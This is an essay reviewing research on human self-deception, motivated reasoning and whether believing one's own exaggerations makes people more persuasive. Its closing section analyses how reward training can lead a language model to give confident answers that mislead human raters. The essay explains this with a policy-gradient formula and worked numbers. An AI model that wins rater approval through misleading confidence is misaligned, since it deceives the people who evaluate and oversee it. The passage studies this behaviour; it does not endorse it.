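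Direct evidence was scarce when the article by von Hippel and Trivers appeared. In his commentary, *Get Thee to a Laboratory* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning complained that after a quarter of a century, supporters of the hypothesis were still assembling indirect findings. He thought it should be easy to test whether people who first persuade themselves of something untrue are more persuasive to others.

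## How do people come to believe what suits them, and do they still store the truth?

Dunning's test requires people who have talked themselves into something untrue, so it matters how they do that and whether they still store the truth. If the car seller never opened the inspection report, nobody could learn what it said by examining him, however good the instrument. But if he read it in March and sincerely denies in June that it mentioned a problem, he may still have its contents in memory.

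*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave what became the standard account of how wishes affect beliefs. Kunda first considers people who only want to be right. They tend to think harder and make fewer errors, though extra effort doesn't help if their method is bad. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that she reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less swayed by first impressions, but only if they were told this before they saw the evidence.

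According to Kunda, people who want a particular answer try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Popular accounts of motivated reasoning tend to leave out this reasoning. The bias lies in what people retrieve from memory while building the case. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have argued for the opposite if they had wanted to.

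People need a plausible case for what they want to believe, so they can't believe just anything. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith got students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable and exciting. These students later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while students who hadn't praised it gave it −0.45. Their ratings were higher, but still far from "exciting". Kunda and her colleagues found the same limit when they led students to think that introversion was good for them. Extraverts then described themselves as less extraverted, but still as much more extraverted than introverts did. The seller can probably persuade himself that a noisy gearbox is fine, but he would have more trouble if it had stopped working altogether.

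### Looking, stopping, checking and remembering

A wish can affect whether someone looks for the truth at all. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let participants choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. About three quarters chose $5 each. In another version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they didn't know which option was better for the stranger unless they clicked a button, which was free. Nearly half never clicked, and where the $6 option left the stranger with $1, only about 38% chose $5 each. The groups were small. Those who didn't click knew they hadn't looked, so they were wilfully ignorant in Holton's sense and didn't need a false belief.

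Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey describe something closer to self-deception in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). They followed people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. A genetic test can show who carries the mutation, but few people took it. Untested participants were optimistic about their health and made decisions about children and retirement much as if they knew they didn't carry the mutation.

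People who do look for evidence can stop as soon as they like the answer. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), which Decision Science News summarises, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a paper strip. Some were told that a change of colour meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those who had been told that a change meant they were healthy watched it for much longer before they accepted the result. In a companion experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. Decision Science News reports that participants who liked him kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

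Thomas Gilovich suggests that we ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim we like and "Must I believe this?" of a claim we dislike. The first standard is very easy to meet. To explain the extra scrutiny we give claims we dislike, Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed that an argument against something people believe prompts them to search their memory for material to refute it.

Kunda's own experiment on caffeine, which Mele finds especially persuasive, shows this selective doubt in people with something to lose. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine caused a breast disease whose advanced stages were linked to cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The men had nothing to fear from the disease, and among them the heavy consumers were slightly *more* convinced. When Kunda made the danger sound milder, the women who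 consumed a lot of caffeine found the evidence as convincing as the other women did. Mele points out that the threatened women could have stayed unconvinced either by finding fault with the article or by reading it carelessly. A careless reader, unlike a critical one, might not know what the article says.

People also remember the evidence in ways that suit them. In the work on introversion, students who thought it desirable were quicker to recall occasions when they had been introverted, and slower to recall occasions when they had been outgoing. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, found a similar bias outside the laboratory. They studied managers who repeatedly competed for bonuses and learned each time how they had done against the others. The managers remembered their past results as better than they were and overestimated their future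 results, and those with more inflated memories also made more inflated predictions. They had real money at stake, but it depended on how well they performed, not on how accurately they remembered their performance.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that we should expect all this if reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. Someone trying to win an argument benefits from collecting reasons for his own side and leaving the objections to his opponent. When he hears someone else's argument, he should be demanding, or people will mislead him. So Mercier and Sperber expect people to criticize other people's arguments well but their own poorly.

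Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others tested this with a trick in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. The experimenters later showed them some of their own answers and explanations as if they were someone else's. Among participants who didn't spot the trick, more than half rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

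That result is a problem for the assumption that a self-deceiver has either buried the truth or never had it. These participants had everything they needed to see their mistake but hadn't put it together, and they would have if the argument had been a stranger's. The result also separates Mercier and Sperber's theory from Trivers's. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, an arguer needs good-sounding reasons, and it doesn't matter whether he is still aware of the facts.

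### Wishes or earlier beliefs?

An old objection applies to nearly everything above. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning without motives, by arguing that people drew flattering conclusions because those were more plausible given what they already believed. Some psychologists eventually decided that no experiment could settle the dispute, at least for how people explain their own successes and failures.

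The objection is stronger than it looks, because distrusting a source that contradicts you is often correct. Suppose a reader thinks that a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one may as well toss a coin. The study reports that some claim is true, and before reading it the reader gave that claim a probability of *p*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the study is sound is now

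$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)}{0.9p + 0.1(1-p) + 0.5}.$$

After reading the same study, a reader who already thought the claim 80% likely should be 60% confident that the study is sound, while a reader who thought it 20% likely should be 34% confident. They disagree about the quality of the research even though neither wants the claim to be true or false.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand apply this point to politics in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). In a typical study, researchers randomly give Democrats and Republicans evidence that either suits their party or doesn't, and find that people rate the evidence that suits their party more highly. Random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of party here, because evidence that suits a person's party usually also fits what that person already believed.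 Edwards and Smith's result appears to have the same ambiguity, since they wrote about prior beliefs.

How well do the other experiments survive? Most people expect to be healthy, so Ditto and Lopez's participants had a reason to find a bad result surprising and to give the strip more time. I.e. the waiting alone doesn't prove much. The caffeine study does better. A woman who has drunk six cups a day for years without harm has some evidence that the article is wrong, but it would be odd for that evidence to count only when the disease is serious. (It isn't impossible. She might reason that if coffee were really that dangerous she would have heard about it by now.)

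Other researchers have tested for the motive directly. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) used the same kind of setting as Festinger and Carlsmith, in which people shift their attitudes after freely speaking or writing against them, but first gave participants an inert pill. Participants who thought the pill would make them tense didn't change their attitudes, apparently because they blamed their discomfort on it. If people simply inferred their opinions from what they had just written, the pill shouldn't have mattered. Kunda reasonably treats this as good evidence that the attitude change involves more than cold inference. Claude Steele and Thomas Liu found that the change also disappeared when people had another way to feel good about themselves.

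A newer approach relies on the formula above giving 50% when *p* is exactly one half, whichever way the study reports. Economists have asked people for a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, then sent them a message, from a source that may or may not be truthful, that the real answer is higher or lower. Someone with no preference about the answer should trust either message equally. On politically charged questions, people tend to put more trust in the message that favours their side. The design removes the most obvious effect of earlier beliefs, but not every effect. Someone who thinks false news usually flatters the other party has a reason to distrust such news even without wanting it to be false.

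The critics are right that much of the classic evidence on partisans can't separate wishes from beliefs. The remaining effect of wishes is real, but its size is uncertain. No single experiment can show where the earlier belief came from. If the seller doubts the mechanic because he has long believed that this make of car never fails, his doubt may be reasonable given that belief, but he may hold the belief because he has sold the make for twenty years.

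### Looking for the truth underneath

Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim thought they could detect people who believed the truth while denying it. In *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (1979), they set a demanding standard. A self-deceived person must hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

Gur and Sackeim played 60 students recordings of their own and other people's voices and asked whose each voice was. They also measured the electrical conductance of the students' skin, which rises with sweating and tends to react more strongly to a person's own voice. When students got a voice wrong, their skin often reacted as if they had got it right, and they seemed unaware of making errors. Gur and Sackeim then had another 60 students experience either success or failure before the task. Those who had failed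 were more likely to miss their own voices, as if they were avoiding themselves. Those who had succeeded were more likely to mistake other people's voices for their own.

People still cite this clever experiment, but Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, found almost exactly the same mismatch between what people said and how their skin reacted when the voice belonged to someone else. Few people have a motive to hide another person's voice from themselves. Gibbins and Douglas also offered other explanations for the effects of success and failure, and concluded that the burden of proof still lay with Gur and Sackeim.

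Mele denies that the results, even if they were solid, would show two contradictory beliefs. A man's pulse can quicken at a smell before he identifies it, and that doesn't mean part of him believes "this is my grandmother's kitchen". Likewise, a listener's skin may respond to the familiarity of a voice without anything in the listener encoding whose voice it is.

A recent experiment with the same measure has a similar problem. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception* reports that people sweated most when they lied about their performance, least when they told the truth, and an intermediate amount when they weren't sure how they had done. The researchers interpreted this intermediate result as a sign of unconscious deception. Uncertainty could also explain it, since people who make a claim that may turn out to be wrong have a reason to be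 a little nervous even if they don't secretly know the truth.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, observed the behaviour of 38 students who, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), thought they had signed up for a study of the medical side of athletics. The students held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Between the two tests, Quattrone and Tversky told some of them that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told the rest that such people tolerate it worse.

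How long you can keep your arm in cold water may be a sign of how long you will live, but it can't change it, and the sign is worthless if you produce it on purpose. Even so, 27 of the 38 participants changed their times in whichever direction meant a long life. Only nine admitted trying to. Most of those who denied it concluded that they were the long-lived type, while most of those who admitted it did not.

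Quattrone and Tversky thought that the deniers knew at some level what they had done. The pattern fits that view, because good news that you made up is reassuring only if you don't notice that you made it up. But a person can try to do something without believing that he is trying, as when a walker speeds up slightly because someone is overtaking him, and Mele rejects this demonstration of contradictory beliefs too. Some of the deniers may have lied to the experimenters. Others may really have felt the cold differently after hearing how healthy people feel it, which would be a placebo effect and involve no concealment.

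Later researchers proposed something less dramatic than two opposed beliefs. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes an experiment in which women changed how long they tolerated pain when this was supposedly a sign of how good their skin would be in future, while their reports of how hard they had tried went the other way. The paper's explanation is that people divide their belief between two possible causes, "I chose to do that" and "it just happened", and shift the balance towards the more flattering one. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), who had people track dots on a screen, argue in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that this works only where there is room for doubt about which of the two it was. This fits well with Kunda's limit, because people who can measure exactly how hard they are trying have no room to choose the flattering explanation.

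None of these experiments directly tests whether lost information can be recovered, though Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, comes closer. His participants took an intelligence test and got some feedback on how they compared with others. Good feedback was still raising their opinion of themselves a month later. Bad feedback lowered it at first, but the effect faded, and they remembered bad feedback less accurately than good.

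When Zimmermann offered more money for accurate recall at the end of the month, people's memory for bad feedback improved. Because the offer came at the end, it couldn't have made them rehearse the bad news earlier, and could only help them find what they had already stored. The larger payment may also have made people more willing to report something unpleasant that they had remembered all along. In that case they weren't deceived, only reluctant to admit the bad news in front of an experimenter. Under either explanation, people still stored at least some of the truth, since money should not have been able to recover feedback that had vanished from memory.

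### Does self-deception need a stored truth?

Von Hippel and Trivers count any handling of information that favours what a person wants to be true as self-deception, from not looking to not remembering. Several of the psychologists who commented on their article in 2011 thought this far too broad. Pinker wants to reserve the term for dual representation, in which the mind holds both the truth and the falsehood, and this fits his argument about the thermometer. If evolution really did build a system for fooling audiences, that system should keep a true copy somewhere for the speaker's own use, because a mind that merely loses the truth has been damaged.

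In his commentary *Self-Deception: A Paradox Revisited* (2011), Albert Bandura argued instead that nobody can literally believe what he knows to be false. In his view, people avoid finding out things they would rather not know, and having an inkling of something isn't the same as knowing it. Anthony Greenwald had already suggested how this could work by comparing it to junk mail. You can tell from the envelope that you don't want what is inside, and throw it away without ever learning the contents.

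In their reply, von Hippel and Trivers declined to make a stored truth part of the definition of self-deception. They stressed that the bias often goes away when people feel secure about themselves, as in Steele and Liu's experiment, and took this to mean that self-deceivers are able to deal with the facts fairly. That is a good reason to think a motive is at work, but it doesn't show that self-deceivers already store the truth, because people who would look at the facts when they feel secure may not have looked at them yet.

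Some of this disagreement is over a word, and the question of detection doesn't depend on settling it. The seller who left the report in the drawer has at most a suspicion. Questioning might reveal his unease, or that he keeps steering the conversation away from paperwork, but it can't reveal what was wrong with the gearbox. The same is true of a seller who took one short drive, heard nothing and stopped there.

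A seller who read the mechanic's report and then talked himself out of believing it can still tell you that the mechanic found worn gears, though he'll add that the mechanic was careless. A test for disbelief in his own words would detect none, because he believes them. But polygraph examiners can use the concealed information test, which detects recognition by checking whether a suspect reacts to details that only someone involved would know. If asked about several possible faults, this seller might well react to the worn gears.

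Only the seller who accepted the report and later forgot it resembles the person Gur and Sackeim were looking for. Zimmermann's results make such a seller plausible, but they show only that money can improve recall, which falls short of dual representation. A hidden truth may remain after biased recall, though not after biased gathering, and how much of it survives probably depends on how well the person took it in before starting to forget.

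## Are people more persuasive when they believe their own exaggerations?

The car seller gains by fooling himself only if having to sell the car makes him more inclined to believe it is sound, and believing this helps him sell it. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other. A seller might talk himself into a falsehood that doesn't help him sell, as he would if self-deception were only the by-product that Van Leeuwen describes. Or sincere sellers might sell more even though the prospect of a sale makes nobody more sincere. Since about 2014, researchers have tested both claims directly, usually by paying people to convince strangers that they had done well on a test.

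### Does an audience change what people believe?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people in a Munich laboratory a ten-minute intelligence test and sorted them into anonymous groups of four. They told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" face to face that they had come in the top two of their group. The other half did not know this yet. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two. Honest answers gave them the best chance of winning a €3 prize, so contestants had no reason to exaggerate here, even if they planned to bluff the employers later.

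Half the people in groups of four are in the top two, so well-judged answers should average 50%. The uninformed half averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It is no longer significant without one person in the uninformed group who put their chance at 5%. Schwardmann and van der Weele then repeated this part with 400 new people and found a bigger gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006), which is much stronger evidence than the original result. In the follow-up, they also tested for other motives, such as easing guilt about lying, enjoying the thought of a good result or appearing consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them. Their evidence that the motive was to be more persuasive was only suggestive.

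Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, used essays instead of interviews. They gave 600 people an online general-knowledge quiz. Half wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their own scores, with pay for accurate estimates. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. The groups did about equally well on the quiz, but the people who wrote first gave estimates that were 0.8 questions higher relative to their true scores.

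Soldà and colleagues call this overconfidence, but both groups underestimated their scores. Participants who estimated first were 1.4 questions too low, while those who wrote first were more accurate, at 0.6 too low. The group that wrote first did overrate its standing against other participants by more, 23 percentile points compared with 19. A smaller laboratory version with 100 students is easier to interpret, because those who wrote first overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions and the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

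The writers gave their estimates after finishing the essay, so writing it may have raised those estimates. Festinger and Carlsmith's students similarly came to like a dull task after praising it. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants had only heard that an interview was coming, so their experiment better tests whether expecting an audience is enough to raise people's estimates.

Some of Soldà and colleagues' participants could pick ten quiz questions and find out whether they had got them right. Online, people about to write the essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for people about to estimate their scores. The essay writers' 80% almost exactly matched their overall performance, so their choices didn't flatter them. The gap arose because the other group picked questions they had more often got wrong, which is sensible if you want an accurate estimate,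 since checking an answer you are sure of tells you little. In the laboratory, the essay writers' choices did flatter them, making them look 12 percentage points better than they were.

In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) offered 306 people online a bonus for writing persuasively about a man called Mark. Some had to make him seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and others could give whatever impression they formed. Before writing, they watched short videos of Mark and could stop whenever they wanted. Some viewers saw him do good deeds first and then behave steadily worse, while others saw the reverse order. People who had to make him seem likeable stopped sooner when the good deeds came first, much as Ditto and Lopez's participants stopped testing once they had the result they wanted.

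All these people were beginners at persuasion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) instead studied debaters at international competitions, where each team is assigned a side at random and has 15 minutes to prepare. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries just before they spoke. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, for example, debaters had to judge how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone did the UK more harm than good.

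On average, debaters arguing for a motion held factual beliefs that favoured it by 7 percentage points more than those of debaters arguing against it. They were also 6 points surer that teams on their side would win in the other rooms. Both gaps remained after an hour of listening to the opposition. Experienced debaters showed only about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 and found no clear effect. Adjudicators, who had no side to argue, had a 69% chance of winning the accuracy prize and debaters had a 65% chance, so with €50 at stake the bias cost a debater about €2, a small example of the cost *C* in the earlier inequality.

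The debates are good evidence that having to argue for something changes what people believe, but weaker evidence that they change their beliefs to avoid detection. Everyone in the room knows that the sides were assigned by chance, so a debater who looks insincere reveals nothing, and a judge has no reason to punish her for it. If people came to believe their own arguments purely as a defence against lie detection, they should hardly do so here. Trivers could reply that the habit carries over from ordinary life, where it does help. Preparation is a more mundane cause, and one that Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

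The shifts were also about a fifth as large as the average in the earlier laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. In one of those, a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and others, students bargained over a mock lawsuit. Students who learned their side before reading the case papers disagreed more about what would be fair than those who learned it afterwards. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and found an effect about half the original size. So the prospect of persuading others probably changes people's beliefs, but by less than the early studies suggested.

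### Does believing it help?

The simplest test is whether people who overrate themselves are also overrated by others. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, tested this with students, of whom there were 72 according to Newcastle University (2014). Near the start of a course and again six weeks later, the students predicted their own marks and each other's. Judged against their eventual marks, 29 were overconfident, 32 were underconfident and 11 were about right. Students who predicted higher marks for themselves also received higher predictions from their classmates, regardless of how they eventually scored. Newcastle University suggests that such people may rise to influential positions in banks and take greater risks there, but grade predictions by 72 students are weak evidence for that.

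The study did not randomize anything, so an outgoing or attractive student may think well of herself because other people already do. Comparing students' and classmates' predictions with the final mark can also suggest deception where there was none. Suppose a student and his classmates all expect him to get 65, but he gets 50 because he was ill on the day of the exam. He then counts as 15 points overconfident, and his classmates count as overrating him by 15 points. Comparing only the predictions avoids this problem, but it shows only that confident students impress their classmates, whether or not they have good reason to be confident.

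Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided these problems by changing people's confidence at random. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two virtual urns. For contestants in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and for everyone else it held 5 black and 15 red. A black ball was therefore good news, but contestants outside the top two still had a one in four chance of seeing one. By Bayes' rule, a contestant who had put her chances of being in the top two at 60% should move up to 82% after a black ball and down to 33% after a red one.

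Two contestants who both finished in the bottom half did equally badly on the test, so if only one of them draws black, chance alone decided who got the encouraging news. Across many such pairs, those who drew black should not differ systematically from the others in looks, charm or upbringing. If employers rate them higher, the extra confidence must be the reason, as long as drawing black doesn't help them in any other way, for instance by giving them something to boast about. So each contestant said just one sentence, stating the probability that they were in the top two, and the employer then had a few seconds to study them. Employers earned money for judging correctly.

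Among contestants with the same true standing, those who drew a black ball got ratings 5.7 percentage points higher (p = 0.02). Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's rating by 0.32 points. This estimate comes from only 96 contestants, so the true figure could easily be half as large or one and a half times as large.

The prospect of an interview raised people's confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each point of confidence added 0.32 points to an employer's rating. Taken together, these results from the two halves of the experiment imply that the prospect of an interview should improve people's ratings by only 1.3 to 2 points out of 100. Each employer's ratings of four contestants also had to add up to 200, so raising one contestant's rating meant lowering another's. If all four inflated their opinions of themselves equally, none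 would benefit.

The experiment also doesn't test self-deception itself, because a contestant who draws a misleading black ball and believes it is honestly mistaken, like the seller who trusted his mechanic. It shows that confidence from an outside source helps, but we have to assume that confidence people have talked themselves into works just as well. It may not if, as McKay and his colleagues argued, self-deceivers only half believe what they say.

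The essay experiments provide weaker evidence on this point. Reviewers guessed scores about half a question higher for Soldà and colleagues' participants who wrote first, but they didn't find those essays any more convincing. Soldà and colleagues used the random order of the tasks to estimate the effect of belief itself, as Schwardmann and van der Weele used the ball. Among participants who could choose their feedback, they estimated that believing you got one more question right raises the reviewers' guess by about 0.6 questions. The effect wasn't significant for the online sample alone.

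This calculation assumes that the order of the tasks could affect the essays only by changing what the writers believed. Soldà and colleagues admit that this assumption is restrictive. It is probably false, because a writer who has just checked ten easy questions can truthfully tell the reviewers that she got nine right, while an equally confident writer may have no such figure to quote. In the journal version, they call the evidence on persuasiveness only suggestive.

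Smith, Trivers and von Hippel's experiment has the same weakness. Writers who had formed a more slanted opinion of Mark also wrote more persuasive essays about him. But a writer who stopped watching the videos after Mark's good deeds also had different material to work with, and his essay may have persuaded people because of what it left out. A writer who had seen every video and didn't believe the slanted account could have left out the same things on purpose.

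Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters who had already favoured their assigned side before they knew which side they would argue. Sides were assigned at random, which makes this a fairly clean test of whether belief helps. However, the link was significant only at the 10% level, and Schwardmann and colleagues treat it as no more than indicative. They analysed individual scores, which feed into a debate's result, rather than wins. With more than 2,000 speeches in the analysis, a large advantage would have been hard to miss. Even the small advantage may not come from sincerity, since people who already agree with a position have often read more about it.

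In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) had people take turns making true and false statements to one another. Those who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire were generally less credible and less confident when they lied. This appears to count against Trivers's theory, but the lies were deliberate, and he never claimed that people prone to self-deception would be good at deliberate lies. An earlier finding by Wright and colleagues is a bigger problem for him. People who deceived others well were also good at spotting lies, whereas Humphrey thought that self-deceivers would lose insight into other people's deceit. If Humphrey is right, the good deceivers in these experiments probably weren't fooling themselves.

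The 2022 review *The better to fool you with*, by Butterworth, Trivers and von Hippel, is much more favourable to the theory. Trivers and von Hippel proposed the theory in its current form, and von Hippel co-authored both essay experiments. This is a reason to put more weight on Schwardmann and van der Weele, who had no theory of their own to defend and had the strongest design, though it doesn't make the reviewers wrong.

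### Is it the belief or only the confidence?

Confident people can persuade without believing anything false. They may have good reason to be confident, have a confident manner, or be bluffing. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, found that people overstate their abilities when doing so might scare a rival out of a contest, though Soldà and colleagues mention evidence from the same work that people may not be fully aware that they are overstating. If bluffers can look as confident as believers, self-deception has no advantage, even if confidence is persuasive. Testing this requires comparing believers with skilled liars who make the same claim, which few studies do.

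Schwardmann and van der Weele come closest to testing this, because they recorded both what contestants privately believed and the probability they stated aloud. With the stated number held fixed, each extra point of private confidence still raised the employer's rating by 0.29 points. If two contestants both say "80%", but one believes it and the other privately thinks his chances are 50%, the believer would be rated about 9 points higher on this estimate, with a margin of error from 1 point to 16. Since both said the same thing, the employer can only be responding to how they look and sound.

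This is the best evidence for the idea in Trivers's 1976 foreword, but it isn't very strong. The ball was random, but contestants chose how much to exaggerate, and people who say 80 while thinking 50 may come across worse for other reasons. The contestants were also amateurs, whereas a man who has sold cars for twenty years has had plenty of practice at calling them "sound". We can't tell from the experiment whether an employer would notice anything odd about him. To find out, researchers would have to assign the statements at random and let some of the liars rehearse.

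If believers do better because they don't give themselves away, private confidence should matter most when the audience knows what to look for. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this by first giving employers in a third of the sessions a three-minute tutorial on the signs of lying. The contestants' confidence made no measurable difference to these employers, who were good at picking out the people who had really done well, which at face value contradicts the prediction. But very few contestants in these sessions happened to draw a misleading ball, so it was hard to separate confidence from ability, and Schwardmann and van der Weele report the results mainly for completeness. The contestants also didn't know about the tutorial, so these sessions can't show whether people deceive themselves more when they expect a sharper audience, which was the test most likely to separate Trivers's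 theory from the by-product view.

Most of these experiments also concern people's opinions of their own abilities. Von Hippel and Trivers treat the benefit of unwarranted confidence as separate from that of hiding a particular lie. A contestant who thinks he did rather well on a puzzle test has no specific fact to hide, such as a car's grinding gearbox, and he will probably never learn anything that directly contradicts him. Evidence about him may not apply to someone who does have such a fact to hide.

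### When the audience finds out

Laboratory studies usually end once the audience has given its rating, but a car buyer can later find out that the seller exaggerated. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports Mercier's view that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, and von Hippel's reply that self-deception is "a tool that works" for people who depend on persuasion. They may be thinking of different sellers, since being found out matters more to the only dealer in a small town than to someone who will never see the buyer again.

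How much overconfident people lose when they are found out seems to depend on how they showed their confidence. Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013), in *This Examined Life*, noticed that overconfident people in earlier experiments had impressed others with a relaxed manner and a factual tone of voice, not with bold claims that someone could easily refute. In 2019 Elizabeth Tenney and others tested whether this mattered. Participants judged possible advisers or collaborators who were either overconfident or cautious, and later learned how well those people had actually performed. Overconfidence helped at first in every case. After the performance was revealed, people who had put their confidence into words came off worse than the cautious ones. People who had shown it only in their manner still came off better, presumably because it is hard to hold someone to a tone of voice.

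In other experiments, Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore found no penalty for overconfidence. They reported in 2013 that group members still thought well of colleagues after learning that those colleagues had been overconfident. People may be more forgiving of a teammate who overrated himself on a group task than of an adviser they were relying on.

These experiments don't test what looked like the strongest part of the theory, that people punish a sincere falsehood less than a lie. Audiences learned that someone had been wrong, but not whether that person had believed the claim. To test this, researchers would need to tell everyone that the same claim was false, give only some of them evidence that the speaker had known it, and compare how much each group lowered its rating of the speaker. Any difference in punishment may matter more to the seller than a few points on an interviewer's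 rating.

### Speaking and writing

If sincere people are more persuasive because liars look nervous, their advantage should shrink in writing, which hides the face and voice and gives the writer time to think. This matters for the comparison with language models, which often have only text to persuade with.

| | Face to face: Schwardmann and van der Weele | Essays: Soldà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
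| How far having to persuade raised people's beliefs | 0.31 standard deviations | 0.11 online, about 0.3 in the laboratory |
| Effect of belief on the audience's estimate | 0.32 points for each point | about 0.6 questions for each question |
| What changed the speaker's belief | A randomly misleading ball | The order of the tasks |
| Effect when the stated claim is the same | 0.29 points for each point | Not measured |

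The evidence doesn't clearly show that people deceive themselves less when they only have to write. The online essay writers seemed to, but they were working at home for small sums, which may explain the result. The students who wrote their essays in a laboratory raised their opinions of themselves about as much as the Munich contestants did, although the difference wasn't significant with only 100 students. Contrary to the prediction, the debaters shifted their beliefs somewhat more at online tournaments than at in-person ones, but this could be chance, and a video call still conveys their faces and voices.

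The second row also does not establish that belief helps writers twice as much as speakers. The figure for essays depends on the doubtful assumption that the order of the tasks affected only belief, and the experiments differed in country, test and payment. A proper comparison would require the same people to make the same false claim both in person and in writing.

Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that confident contestants in the interviews owed about half their advantage to the number they stated and half to how they came across. Writing would remove roughly the second half, leaving only the number, and a liar can write any number he likes. Similarly, in a 2010 study, *See No Evil*, Jeffrey Hancock and others found that highly motivated liars were more successful when typing than when talking face to face. Wanting to be believed tends to make people look shifty, which typing hides.

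Sellers who believe their own exaggerations may still write differently from liars. DePaulo and colleagues found that liars give less detail and tell less convincing stories, and both differences could show in a written advertisement. A seller who thinks his car is sound has probably collected reasons for thinking so, such as the new clutch, the quiet test drive and the careful previous owner. He can list these, but so can a liar who has time to prepare.

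## Could training produce a model that misleads raters without representing the falsehood?

The people in those experiments had some idea of how they had done on the test before anyone paid them to persuade. A language model may have no idea whether its answer is right, and training can still make the answer more convincing. In the simplest version of training on scores, the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, the answer gets a score *r*(*y*), and the weights θ change by

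$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *b* is the average score of its answers to that prompt, and η sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The step therefore makes an answer more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. The difference *r*(*y*) − *b* is called the advantage. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used proximal policy optimization, a common variant that works on the same principle but limits how far one step can go.

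This rule has no term for belief. Suppose a model can answer a hard question in two styles. Raters approve a hedged answer 50% of the time and a confident answer with cited support 70% of the time. If both styles are equally likely at first, the average approval rate is 60%, so the hedged style has an advantage of −0.1 and the confident style has an advantage of +0.1. Training therefore makes the confident style more common. Once it makes up 80% of answers, the average is 66% and its advantage falls to +0.04, but the advantage never turns negative. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the confident style stops growing before it reaches 100%. If the penalty has strength β, the odds of the confident style that maximize approval minus the penalty are its starting odds times *e*<sup>0.2/β</sup>. For β = 0.1, that is about 88% of answers.

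A confident answer earns the same approval whether or not the model knows the answer, but that knowledge can still affect which behaviour training favours. Suppose confident answers are right half the time, and raters approve 85% of the right ones, 55% of the wrong ones and 50% of hedged answers. Always answering confidently would average 70% approval, while hedging whenever the confident answer would be wrong would average 67.5%. If sharper raters approved every right answer and only 40% of confident wrong ones, always answering confidently would still average 70%, but hedging when wrong would average 75%. Training would then favour a model that uses what it knows about whether it is right.

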